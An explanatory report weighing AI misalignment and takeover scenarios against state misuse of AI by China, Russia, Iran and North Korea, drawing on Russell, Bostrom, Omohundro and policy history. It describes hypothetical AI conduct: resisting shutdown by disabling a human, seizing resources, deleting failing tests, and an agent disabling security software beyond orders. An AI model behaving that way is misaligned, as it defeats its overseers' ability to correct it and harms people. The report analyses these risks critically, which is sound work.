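# Could AI turn on humans for the planet's sake, or is its use by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the greater threat?

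## The two threats and the terms for comparing them

In February 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told the BBC that his "real fears" about artificial intelligence (AI) were not the ones most people talk about. He feared that "North Korea, or Iran, or even Russia" could quickly adopt the technology and use it for a biological attack. The BBC's *Ex-Google boss fears for AI 'Bin Laden scenario'* reports that he also worries about a lone terrorist doing much the same. He isn't quoted naming the more common fears, but the best known is that an AI system will turn on people of its own accord. In the popular version, it does so because it judges humans to be bad for the planet.

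One fear is that an AI system will turn on people. In this scenario, developers build a system more capable than the people who supervise it. Because of its training or a badly chosen instruction, the system pursues an outcome that people stand in the way of. It acts against them, though nobody ordered the harm, and they fail to stop it. The other fear is that a hostile government will use a capable system to harm another country. The system can work without fault and follow its instructions, and the government does more damage than it could have done without it.

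Both claims could be true. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, took both seriously in a January 2026 essay. Two months later, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, did the same in a statement to the House intelligence committee (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). She called China the most capable competitor in AI and said in the same passage that humans had to stay in control of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

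### Models, agents and goals

Most of the systems in question are language models, which are computer programs with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train a model on an enormous body of text. The model guesses the next word or word fragment, and a procedure compares the guess with the actual text and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next guess. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further on examples and scores that favour useful answers, which turns it into a chatbot. No programmer writes out what the model is to do in each situation.

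A chatbot only produces text, while an AI agent is a model connected to tools. The software around the model treats part of its output as commands, such as to search for something, run a program or send a message. It carries out these commands and feeds the results back to the model, which then produces the next command. This cycle can run for hundreds of steps without a person directing each one. An agent with network access can therefore directly do some kinds of damage that a chatbot could do only if a person acted on its text.

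In this report, a system has a goal if it changes its behaviour with circumstances in whatever way still leads to the same result. For example, when a driver misses a turning or a bridge is closed, a car's navigation unit computes another route to the same address, so reaching that address is its goal. This doesn't imply that the unit is conscious or cares about arriving. An AI agent can have goals in the same sense, but nobody specifies them in full. Part of an agent's goal comes from its instructions and part from its training, and developers have to infer the trained part from how the agent behaves.

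Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. It can be trivial, as when a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails its tests and the agent deletes the tests. The fear of catastrophe concerns the same kind of mismatch in a far more capable system. *How AI could put humanity at risk*, a September 2026 Associated Press article by Ortutay and Chan in the Los Angeles Times, stresses that such a disaster would not need malice, since humans might simply be in the way of whatever the system was doing. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and turns the Earth into paper clip factories. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to acquire more resources and to stay switched on. Researchers call these instrumental goals, and people who want the same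 resources or try to switch the system off are obstacles to them.

This differs from an AI turning on humans for the planet's sake. To remove people because they damage the Earth, an AI has to value the Earth separately from people and rank it higher. It could remove people because they occupy land or control the power supply without having any opinion of them. What chatbots say about humanity is at least a little relevant to the planet version, but for the other version it is more informative to watch what an agent does when something blocks its task. An agent that obeyed a human extremist's instruction to protect nature by killing people would belong with the hostile-government cases, even though its stated purpose was environmental.

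Loss of control is a stronger term than misalignment. It means that people can no longer correct or stop a system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition from Bengio and colleagues under which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An engineer who notices a misaligned agent and shuts it down an hour later has not lost control in this sense. The paper allows for outcomes of permanent loss of control that range from a bad but survivable future to the complete marginalisation of humanity, so it does not have to mean extinction.

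Misuse is harm that a person, group or government causes by deliberately using an AI system. It is not necessarily the milder of the two threats. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* counts as misuse any catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions, and one of its examples is a war of extinction fought with AI systems that follow their operators' wishes.

### Why these four states

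US intelligence agencies group China, Russia, Iran and North Korea together because of those governments' stance towards the United States, which has little to do with AI. According to Dawn, the agencies' March 2025 assessment described all four as running deliberate campaigns to gain an advantage over the US. A year later, Gabbard said that China, Russia and North Korea regard the United States as a strategic competitor and potential adversary, and that Iran was then in active conflict with it. Capability alone does not put a country in the group, since her list of countries developing missiles that could reach American soil includes Pakistan as well as these four.

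The four help each other, and US agencies expect that to continue. But Gabbard described the cooperation as selective and mostly between pairs of states, limited by diverging interests and in some cases by reluctance to confront Washington directly. Grouping the four as adversaries therefore doesn't mean they have a joint AI programme.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has much the same list, based on the activity it sees on computer networks. Its 2025 review, quoted in The Independent, linked hackers from all four countries to the use of language models for tasks such as reconnaissance, sorting stolen data and looking for software flaws. The agency sees differences in their aims. In 2024 it described North Korea's hacking as a way to evade sanctions and raise money, and to collect intelligence, and it described Iran-based hackers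 as aggressive.

China is well ahead of the other three in AI. Gabbard told Congress that it aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, and she named none of the others as a competitor. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, judged China "best positioned" to use AI against British infrastructure in remarks prepared for a speech on 3 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. His points about Russia and Iran concerned attempts on military networks and hostile cyber operations in general. A country can be skilled at hacking without being a leader in AI. North Korea, for example, probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Gabbard.

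Schmidt's list leaves out the strongest of the four, but his worry was about adoption, and a government can use a good model without being able to build a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). It can rent access under a false name or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. The chip export controls that Schmidt supports make it harder to train new models, but do much less to stop a government from using a model that is already on the internet.

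Moscow, Beijing and Tehran have repeatedly denied such operations, and the Chinese state-run *Global Times* responded to Horne on the day of his speech. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026) quotes a Chinese security-industry executive who says that Western countries are the ones turning AI into a weapon. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use a model for offensive cyber operations. A state newspaper has an obvious interest in deflecting the accusation, but the definition of misuse is not limited to four governments, and the list reflects whom Washington and London regard as adversaries.

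### Accident, misuse and structure

Analysts had terms for this contrast before chatbots became common. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) starts from the field's usual division at the time, between accidents and misuse. An accident is harm caused by a system behaving in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading its surroundings and crashing. Misuse is unethical use by people, such as forging video for political disruption. Misalignment counts as an accident, although the word is an awkward fit for a system that competently pursues the wrong goal.

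They objected that both categories consider only the last cause in a chain. So they added structural risk, where AI changes the incentives between actors and harm follows without a malicious user or a faulty system. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missile launchers, a government that feared losing its weapons in a first strike would be under pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The war that followed might not involve any AI system. Making one engineer more careful or deterring one malicious user would do little to reduce this danger.

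Real events mix the categories. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. These pressures were important structural causes of what had looked like a technical accident.

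The most important mixed case for comparing the two threats is a state's own agent exceeding its orders. Suppose an intelligence service tells an agent to copy files from a foreign electricity company without disrupting anything. The agent disables a security program that blocks its way, and part of the grid goes down. The theft is misuse, but the blackout is misalignment because the service did not want it. The government of the country that lost power sees a rival attacking its grid and feels pressure to retaliate, which is structural risk. Attribution, the judgement of who was behind an operation, might identify the right country but miss that nobody ordered the blackout. The example is invented, but companies' agents did act outside their instructions in 2026, and there is no obvious reason why intelligence services' agents could not do the same.

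Later schemes have roughly the same structure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places loss of control under malfunctions. Its headings for systemic risk are labour markets and human autonomy. It has no separate heading for crisis instability between states, on which the 2019 argument relied heavily.

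### Four questions to put to both

Arguments about which threat is greater often compare what state hackers did last year with what some future machine might do. To avoid that mismatch, this report compares the two threats on the same four points: whether each has happened, how bad it could become, what must go wrong first, and what would reduce it.

The question "Has it happened?" needs the same standard of proof for both threats. That standard rules out counting a chatbot's hostile sentence about humanity as an attack, or a spy's use of a chatbot to polish an email as sabotage of a power grid. The evidence also differs, because developers can often inspect their own agents' logs, while the case against a government usually rests on attribution, with some of the grounds kept secret. State hostility in cyberspace is well documented. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK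 Infrastructure* reports Horne's figure of more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, about three quarters of which the NCSC believed to be linked to states. That figure covers incidents with or without AI, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

Severity and likelihood have to be judged separately, as Martin does when he scores his scenarios. He rates war involving advanced AI as high in severity and moderate in plausibility, and a permanent worldwide dictatorship as moderate to high in severity but low in plausibility. He says the scores are first intuitions, so they are better as a model of how to lay out the question than as an answer to it.

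The two threats differ most in what must go wrong before they cause harm. A hostile government already has its motive. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026) expects AI to leave the goals of hostile actors largely unchanged while raising the speed, scale and efficiency of what they do. The open question is uplift, meaning how much more they achieve with AI than with the tools they had before. Ordinary hacking requires few further steps, but a catastrophe requires many more. A biological attack, for example, would still require people to make, deliver and spread a pathogen. An AI system acting on its own would need a harmful goal, enough capability to act on it, and a failure of everyone positioned to stop it. Sometimes humans would also have to give it access. RAND researchers cited in the Los Angeles Times article concluded in 2025 that AI could not at the time cause the use of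 nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards in command systems, but warned that this could change if governments built AI models into the chain of decision.

The remedies overlap only in part. Export controls and checks on who is using a model target hostile users and do nothing about a faulty goal in a model run by its own developer. Better methods for inspecting and correcting models address misalignment, but a perfectly corrected model in the wrong hands would carry out an attack more reliably. Some measures help against both threats, such as repairing the old software weaknesses that Horne blames on decades of "doing tech on the cheap". A runaway agent can exploit those weaknesses as easily as a spy's agent can. Structural risk calls for agreements between rivals, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as evidence that rivals can reach them even when relations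 are tense. But they also report that Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said America would take the path to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and their machines' speed left it at a disadvantage. By that reasoning, fear of a hostile state becomes a reason to field systems that people control less closely.

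## Arguments before 2023 that a machine might remove humans for the planet's sake

Before 2023, writers had described three ways a machine could remove people, and the machine sides with the planet in only one of them. On the moral route, it concludes that people should not exist, or that there should be far fewer of them. On the literal-objective route, its developers give it an environmental target, and it meets the target by a method they would never have accepted. On the instrumental route, it has a goal unrelated to nature, and people are in its way. All three routes assume a superintelligence, meaning a system that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking, but they differ in what else they assume.

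### A machine that judges people harmful

The idea that nature's good could outweigh human lives predates AI. In 1949 the American forester Aldo Leopold proposed a "land ethic", under which an action is right if it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the biotic community and wrong if it tends to do the opposite. That community includes soils, waters, plants and animals, with people as ordinary members. Leopold left no systematic theory for it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) points out, so later philosophers tried to supply one.

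J. Baird Callicott, in *Animal Liberation* (1980), offered an uncompromising version in which the good of the whole community is the highest good. In a passage reproduced in *J. Baird Callicott on Misanthropy* (2008), he reasoned that because people are omnivores, there should perhaps be about twice as many people as bears, allowing for the difference in size. He called the actual population, then a little over four billion, a "global disaster" for the biotic community. There are probably somewhat more than a million bears in the world, so a machine that took this remark as policy would cut humanity to a few million. Even this version doesn't call for extinction.

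Critics objected to what the theory implied for individuals. Peped's *Ethical Theories and the Environment* explains that if the good of the whole requires culling a white-tailed deer, Callicott's ethic makes the culling a duty, and that consistency extends the same duty to people. In 1983 the animal rights philosopher Tom Regan condemned this disregard for individual rights as "environmental fascism". Others treated the implication as a reductio ad absurdum, arguing that any premise leading to it must be false. Callicott himself backed away from the principle long before anyone worried about a machine adopting it. He came to call the essay "infamous" and wrote a second one as an antidote to its excesses.

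Most environmental philosophy does not go nearly as far as that principle. Saying that a forest has value of its own means that people have a prima facie duty not to damage it, which other duties can outweigh. Some philosophers derive every duty towards the environment from duties to the people who live in it. A machine with that view would protect forests for people's sake and would have no reason to remove humans.

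The best-known argument in which a machine itself reaches the moral conclusion is about preventing suffering, not protecting the planet. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagined a benevolent superintelligence that respects the values its creators gave it and is better than people at both ethics and science. By studying minds, it learns that conscious creatures suffer more than they can notice, because evolution has given them an "existence bias" that keeps them attached to life. It also infers from human moral intuitions that relieving suffering is more urgent than adding happiness. Since nobody suffers from not existing, the machine concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

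Metzinger's machine would agree with a follower of the land ethic about human numbers, but about almost nothing else. Callicott's essay had distinguished an ethic based on the pain of sentient creatures from one based on the health of the whole community, and Metzinger's machine follows the first. A machine that followed the land ethic would bring back wolves, while Metzinger's would prefer that no more were born, because wolves suffer too. Metzinger remarks that wild animals would remain a problem even if every human became a "vegan Buddha".

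Metzinger did not assign the scenario a probability, and he said that its empirical premise about how much creatures suffer might be false. New drugs or neurotechnology might also make it false for humans. Anti-natalists think it wrong to bring new people into existence, but they generally don't call for killing anyone. In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor describes the machine as one that people build to help them with ethical deliberation. Such an adviser could reach its bleak conclusion, explain it and do nothing further, but Metzinger predicted that humans would still declare war on it.

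To get from these materials to the popular fear, a machine would have to meet all of the following conditions:

1. It values the biosphere for its own sake.
2. It ranks the biosphere above human lives, so that no rule against killing holds it back.
3. It believes that people will go on doing serious damage and that no gentler measure would prevent it.
4. It trusts its own moral conclusion enough to act without anyone's consent.
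5. It can remove billions of people who resist, without wrecking the biosphere in the process.

Many people value nature for its own sake, and it would not be surprising if a machine did too. The practical conditions for removing humans on those grounds, that it could be done without ruining the Earth and that gentler measures were hopeless, are much harder to meet together. More than 400 nuclear reactors and many chemical plants need staff to keep them safe, and a war against all of humanity would do further damage. A machine capable enough to win such a war without ruining the Earth could presumably also make clean energy and low-impact food cheap, in which case gentler measures would not be hopeless.

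The weakest condition is that the machine would rank the biosphere above human lives. Developers have strong reasons to train that ranking out, and few philosophers defended it, even among those who care about nature. A system might still learn a similar ranking in training, and researchers began testing language models' values once chatbots became common.

### A climate target that a machine takes literally

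Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a version of the argument in which the machine needs no moral judgement, hostility to people or love of the Earth. In the New York Times, Russell (2019) described what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and judge its intelligence by how well it achieves that objective. He then imagined a superintelligent climate control system told to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial concentration. The system works out that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero.

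The Kaya identity, which the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya devised to break down the causes of emissions, shows why such a solution exists:

emissions = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × carbon per unit of energy

GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The equation is true by definition, because population, GDP and energy each appear once above and once below the line and cancel out. The following world figures for 2024 are rounded and count only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

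| Factor | Approximate value | What zero would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 8.2 billion | No people |
| GDP per person | $13,500 | No economic output |
| Energy per dollar of GDP | 5.4 megajoules | Output that takes no energy |
| Carbon dioxide per megajoule | 63 grams | Entirely clean energy |

Population times GDP per person gives a world output of about $111 trillion. At 5.4 megajoules per dollar, that output takes about 600 exajoules of energy (an exajoule is a trillion megajoules). At 63 grams per megajoule, using that energy emits nearly 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

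Suppose a machine's only instruction is to minimise this product, and it can change all four factors. The product is zero if any factor is zero, so a world without people scores the same as a world of 8.2 billion people who use only clean energy. People see an enormous difference between the two because they care about something the instruction leaves out. The machine would have to choose on other grounds, such as speed or certainty. Clean energy for everyone means replacing most of the world's power stations, vehicles and furnaces, and someone could always start burning coal again. If the machine had a quick way to remove people, it could well choose that instead.

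However, the identity describes an economy of people, and a machine's own factories and data centres could keep emitting after everyone was gone. Removing people would end emissions only if the machine's equipment already ran on clean energy, and the machine could have given that technology to people instead. Russell's target is also harder to reach than zero emissions. The air now holds about 425 parts per million of carbon dioxide, up from about 280 before industrialisation, a difference of more than 1,100 billion tonnes. Oceans and plants would absorb part of this over centuries. To remove the excess sooner, the machine would need a huge industry for taking carbon dioxide out of the air, and it would need people to run that industry until robots could.

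If the machine may not reduce the population, it can reduce GDP per person instead. With the other factors unchanged, it could cut emissions by 90% by reducing average output from $13,500 to $1,350 a head, which would leave most of the world destitute. If it may not reduce incomes either, it has to cut the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of output from about 340 grams to 34, through efficiency and cleaner energy. This is the result its developers wanted, but they had to think of both constraints before they switched it on.

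A looser rule, such as a ban on killing, could still let a machine shrink the population. Wells reports in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?* that Russell said on BBC Radio 4 that a system under such a ban might persuade people to have fewer children instead. At one child per couple, the population would head toward zero without anyone dying early. Each generation would be half the size of the last, so after ten generations births would be down to about a thousandth of their original number.

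Constraints also protect only what someone thought to list. In another of Russell's examples, from *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, a future climate summit asks an AI system to reverse ocean acidification. The delegates know about badly specified goals, so they word the request carefully. The system finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

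Russell proposes that machines should no longer be given fixed objectives. A machine's only aim would be to satisfy human preferences, and it would start out unsure of what they are. In an invented example, removing people is worth 100 points if people want only low carbon dioxide, but minus one million if they also want to live. Clean energy is slower and worth 60 in either case. A machine with the fixed objective of lowering carbon dioxide compares 100 with 60 and removes people, whereas an uncertain machine must also weigh the possible loss of one million.

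Now suppose the machine is only 99% sure that carbon dioxide is all that matters, which is still a gross misreading of people. The expected value of removing them is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about −9,900. If the machine asks first, it loses one point for asking but still expects about 98.6, because it thinks people will probably say yes and it loses little if they say no. So it asks, and people say no. With these numbers, asking remains the better choice until the machine's doubt falls below roughly one in a million.

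This protects people from a badly mistaken machine as long as the machine stays uncertain and the interpretations of human preferences it considers include the right one. A machine that is certain but wrong gains nothing from asking. Russell also acknowledges that the eight billion people it could ask want conflicting things. He thought the research could take a decade and that regulation would have to follow. In early experiments, robots inferred preferences from imperfect human demonstrations, but Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) judged it too early to say whether the approach would succeed.

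Some critics thought the remedy unnecessary because an intelligent system would know what its developers had meant. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society to achieve goals humans had given it without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, replied that the system might fully understand the trouble but would have no reason to stop if nothing in its objective counted that trouble as bad.

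The reply works for a machine whose objective is fixed separately from its understanding of people. It is weaker for a language model, which receives instructions in ordinary words and whose developers train it to give answers users find helpful. This training rewards acting on what people probably meant, though not reliably, as when an agent deletes failing tests instead of repairing the program. Still, a model that interprets "restore the climate" as permission to kill everyone has failed at something its developers trained it to do.

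The argument's weakest premise is that people would give enormous power to a machine with one narrow goal and no means of correcting it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a 2019 exchange in which Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, attacked this premise. He said that developers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and compared doing so to building cars without brakes. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argued that the safety culture of advanced societies would eliminate the serious risks. Russell answered that the same culture had produced Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that when it does work, it is because people point out what could go wrong.

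Russell's best evidence came from LeCun's own employer, Facebook. LeCun had mentioned that the company stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof that a large company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. But Facebook also changed the objective, as LeCun said developers would. The example shows that people do install bad objectives, but not whether they could replace one in a system that was able to resist.

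### Goals that have nothing to do with the planet

The instrumental route concerns resistance of that kind. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Steve Omohundro warned that even a chess-playing robot could be harmful. His argument applied to any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, however it works inside. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off or changing its goal, because it would then play less chess or none. More computing power and energy would make it a better player, and it has no built-in concern for anyone it takes them from. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the point about the off switch.

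He also argued that advanced systems of very different designs would behave like this. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up fuel without ever being better off. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has an incentive to remove such inconsistent preferences. In the limit, it acts as if it were maximising a single consistent measure of how good each outcome is. The paper behind the talk, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), calls the resulting tendencies "drives" and says they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

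*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objected that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside the space of moves it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which have no representation of their plug and so can't plan to prevent themselves from being unplugged. But Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that can model how their actions affect the wider world, and an AI agent with access to files and networks is much closer to being such a system.

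In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this into two theses, which he developed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents with very different final goals will probably pursue the same instrumental goals. His list of these includes survival, resources, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking and better technology.

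Modest goals offer less protection than they seem to. LeCun said that a robot would lose interest in surviving once it had delivered the coffee. Bostrom considered an agent that only has to make 32 paper clips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent never has a reason to stop if it has nothing better to do and using resources has no downside for it.

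Bostrom wrote in a footnote that, to such an agent, humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". He argued that a machine that calculates digits of pi would turn on people if it expected to get more digits by destroying them than by cooperating. It would also threaten the natural world, which consists of physical resources too. Salon's *Would artificial superintelligence lead to the end of life on Earth?* (2022) describes superintelligence as an environmental risk to every creature on the planet, which would put it at odds with environmentalists, and calls for a protest movement against it modelled on Extinction Rebellion.

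Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent system might still fail to see that destroying people is wrong. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, a system could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. Russell compares such a system to a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as its driving improves. Neither of them shows that real systems will have dangerous goals. Bostrom presents the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is logically possible, and *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) notes how heavily he relies on the idea that a machine could have stable and overwhelming final goals. Actual training may produce systems that are much less single-minded.

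Even a machine with good ethics might not be reassuring. Metzinger's machine starts from human values, reasons about them better than people can, and reaches a conclusion that nearly everyone would reject. Anyone who relies on moral convergence has to assume that people will be able to accept the machine's conclusions.

LeCun and Pinker had a different objection, that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in Scientific American that intelligence doesn't produce such a drive any more than horns do. Pinker said that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. This is a fair criticism of films about robots that hate their makers, and Russell agrees with it. But his argument doesn't involve any such wish, as he showed with a simple model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human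 may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human.

Let *q* be the chance that the human switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee. The robot succeeds with probability 1 − *q* if it leaves the human alone, and with certainty if it presses the button. For any *q* above zero, pressing the button gives it a better chance of success, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or any feelings about people.

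LeCun and Zador thought that the model left out everything that would stop a real robot. Their objections can be written as two more terms. Let *r* be the chance that an attack provokes others into stopping the robot, and let *h* be a penalty for harming people, on a scale where the coffee is worth 1. The robot then presses the button only if *q* is greater than *r* + *h*. Zador argued that *r* is large, because humans would retaliate and might build protective robots of their own. LeCun argued that any competent developer would include *h*, and that people could add further terms as problems appeared. Because Russell's model sets both terms to zero, it proves that dangerous behaviour can arise without dangerous emotions but does not estimate how often it will. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* says that there was confusion on both sides, and that the useful question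 is how probable it is that seeking power will be the best plan.

Zador also argued that systems so powerful that *r* hardly matters would have many ways to protect themselves without killing anyone, such as putting an impenetrable force field around the off switch. He concluded that killing all humans would almost never be the best plan. Russell replied that a machine nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. Capable systems may well have reasons to evade human control. People often conflate this with the claim that such systems would have reasons to exterminate people, which takes considerably more to show.

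That further step is the weakest premise of the instrumental route. Extermination would be the best plan only if people were a serious obstacle or a valuable source of material, the machine were nearly certain of winning, and no less violent way of securing its goal were as good. RAND later studied the practical question of how hard it would be to kill everyone. The earlier steps are better supported, because a machine with almost any unfinished goal would benefit from staying switched on. Unlike the other two routes, the instrumental route doesn't depend on anyone giving a machine an environmental purpose.

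Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, moderated the exchange and thought the two sides differed partly in how much risk they would accept. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. LeCun believed that threats to humanity's existence "have to be explicitly designed as such". Bengio was less sure. He added that even with perfect safeguards inside a machine, nobody could guarantee that people wouldn't unleash a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed for power, and that such a system wouldn't need to be superintelligent.

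## How governments came to treat AI as a contest between states, 2017 to 2022

The argument over off switches and paper clips was mostly among researchers, while governments worried more that another government would get ahead. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, AI was far from a strategic priority for the US military before 2017. That April the Pentagon set up Project Maven to speed up its use of big data and machine learning. By 2022 Washington was restricting which computer chips China could buy, and military AI was one of its main reasons.

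### China's plan and Putin's remark

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council calls AI "a new focus of international competition". The council said that the major developed countries already had AI strategies to protect their national security, and concluded that China had to seize the initiative. It named falling behind as the threat and listed China's gaps, including basic theory, high-end chips and skilled people.

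Much of the plan concerns civilian uses of AI, such as elder care, courts, farming and traffic. It also calls for civilian and military laboratories to share AI technology to support command decisions and defence equipment.

The council touched on loss of control, but vaguely. It wanted AI to remain "secure and controllable", which in Chinese policy often means that foreign suppliers can't cut off or tamper with the technology. Although its plan was for getting ahead of other countries, it also proposed studying "robot alienation" with them. In Marxism, "alienation" means that something people make comes to dominate them. That would fit a machine escaping its makers, but the council listed the term beside safety supervision without explaining it.

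Six weeks later, on 1 September, Vladimir Putin told Russian school pupils in a televised lesson, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world," as quoted by Meyer (2017) in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. He also spoke of threats that were difficult to predict, without naming any.

Putin's other comments were milder. GantNews reported that he did not want any one "pair of hands" to have a monopoly, and that he promised to share Russian AI as Russia shares its nuclear technology. According to AAP's *Putin* (2017), he predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side would have to surrender once its drones were destroyed. In his opening remarks, which the Kremlin published as *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), he urged the pupils to outdo Russia's competitors and added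 that he wasn't talking about enemies.

Putin was therefore warning about a monopoly, and none of these reports mentions a machine that people can't stop. His offer to share may have been worth little, and it attracted far less attention than his sentence about ruling the world. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits Putin with bringing AI "to the forefront of international politics". That overstates his role, since China's plan and Project Maven both came first.

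### The American commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a 2018 defence bill. Eric Schmidt chaired it and Bob Work was his deputy. Its other members included the heads of Oracle and Amazon's cloud business, both of which sell computing to the government.

NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, warned that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. The commissioners thought China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and they expected AI to worsen the cyber attacks and disinformation that the country already faced from Russia, China and others. The executive summary doesn't name Iran or North Korea, although it warns that cheap AI tools will reach "rogue states".

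The commissioners wrote that "we must win the AI competition", as quoted in The Washington Times (2021). They wanted the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, partly by coordinating export controls on chipmaking equipment with allies.

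NSCAI took machine failure seriously, mainly in connection with weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, it warned that AI-enabled weapons could malfunction, interact in untested ways or misread signals, and so start or escalate a conflict that neither side wanted. It also expected competition to push states to field untested systems and leave less time for human oversight.

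NSCAI also recommended some cooperation with rivals. It proposed that the United States declare that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and ask Russia and China to declare the same. NSCAI admitted that nobody could verify such promises, but argued that they could still help with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side builds a risky command system because it fears the other is building one.

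But the commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because states had not agreed on a definition, inspectors would need access to secret weapons code, and it thought Russian or Chinese commitments would probably be empty. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts this position with the view of human rights and arms control groups, who doubt that fully autonomous weapons can be relied on to comply with the laws of war.

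These passages are about losing control of a conflict, which is a different problem from losing control of an AI system. The summary of NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* covers systems that misclassify things, break down in unfamiliar conditions or are successfully attacked. It recommends constant testing and monitoring, and the first reason it gives is that leaders won't adopt unreliable systems and Congress won't fund them. Testing and monitoring would also help against misalignment, but the summary doesn't mention systems that resist being switched off.

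Defence analysts who left that possibility out generally thought it was remote. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, from a US research organisation that works for the military, set aside warnings that depended on "general AI" because such AI was many decades away, if it was possible at all. The British government was an exception, and said in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously.

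### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, published rules that went further than the commission's executive summary. Exporters now needed a licence to send China chips that combined high processing power with very fast links to other chips. The links matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for this work, exceeded both limits. The rules also covered equipment for making advanced chips, and required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make such chips.

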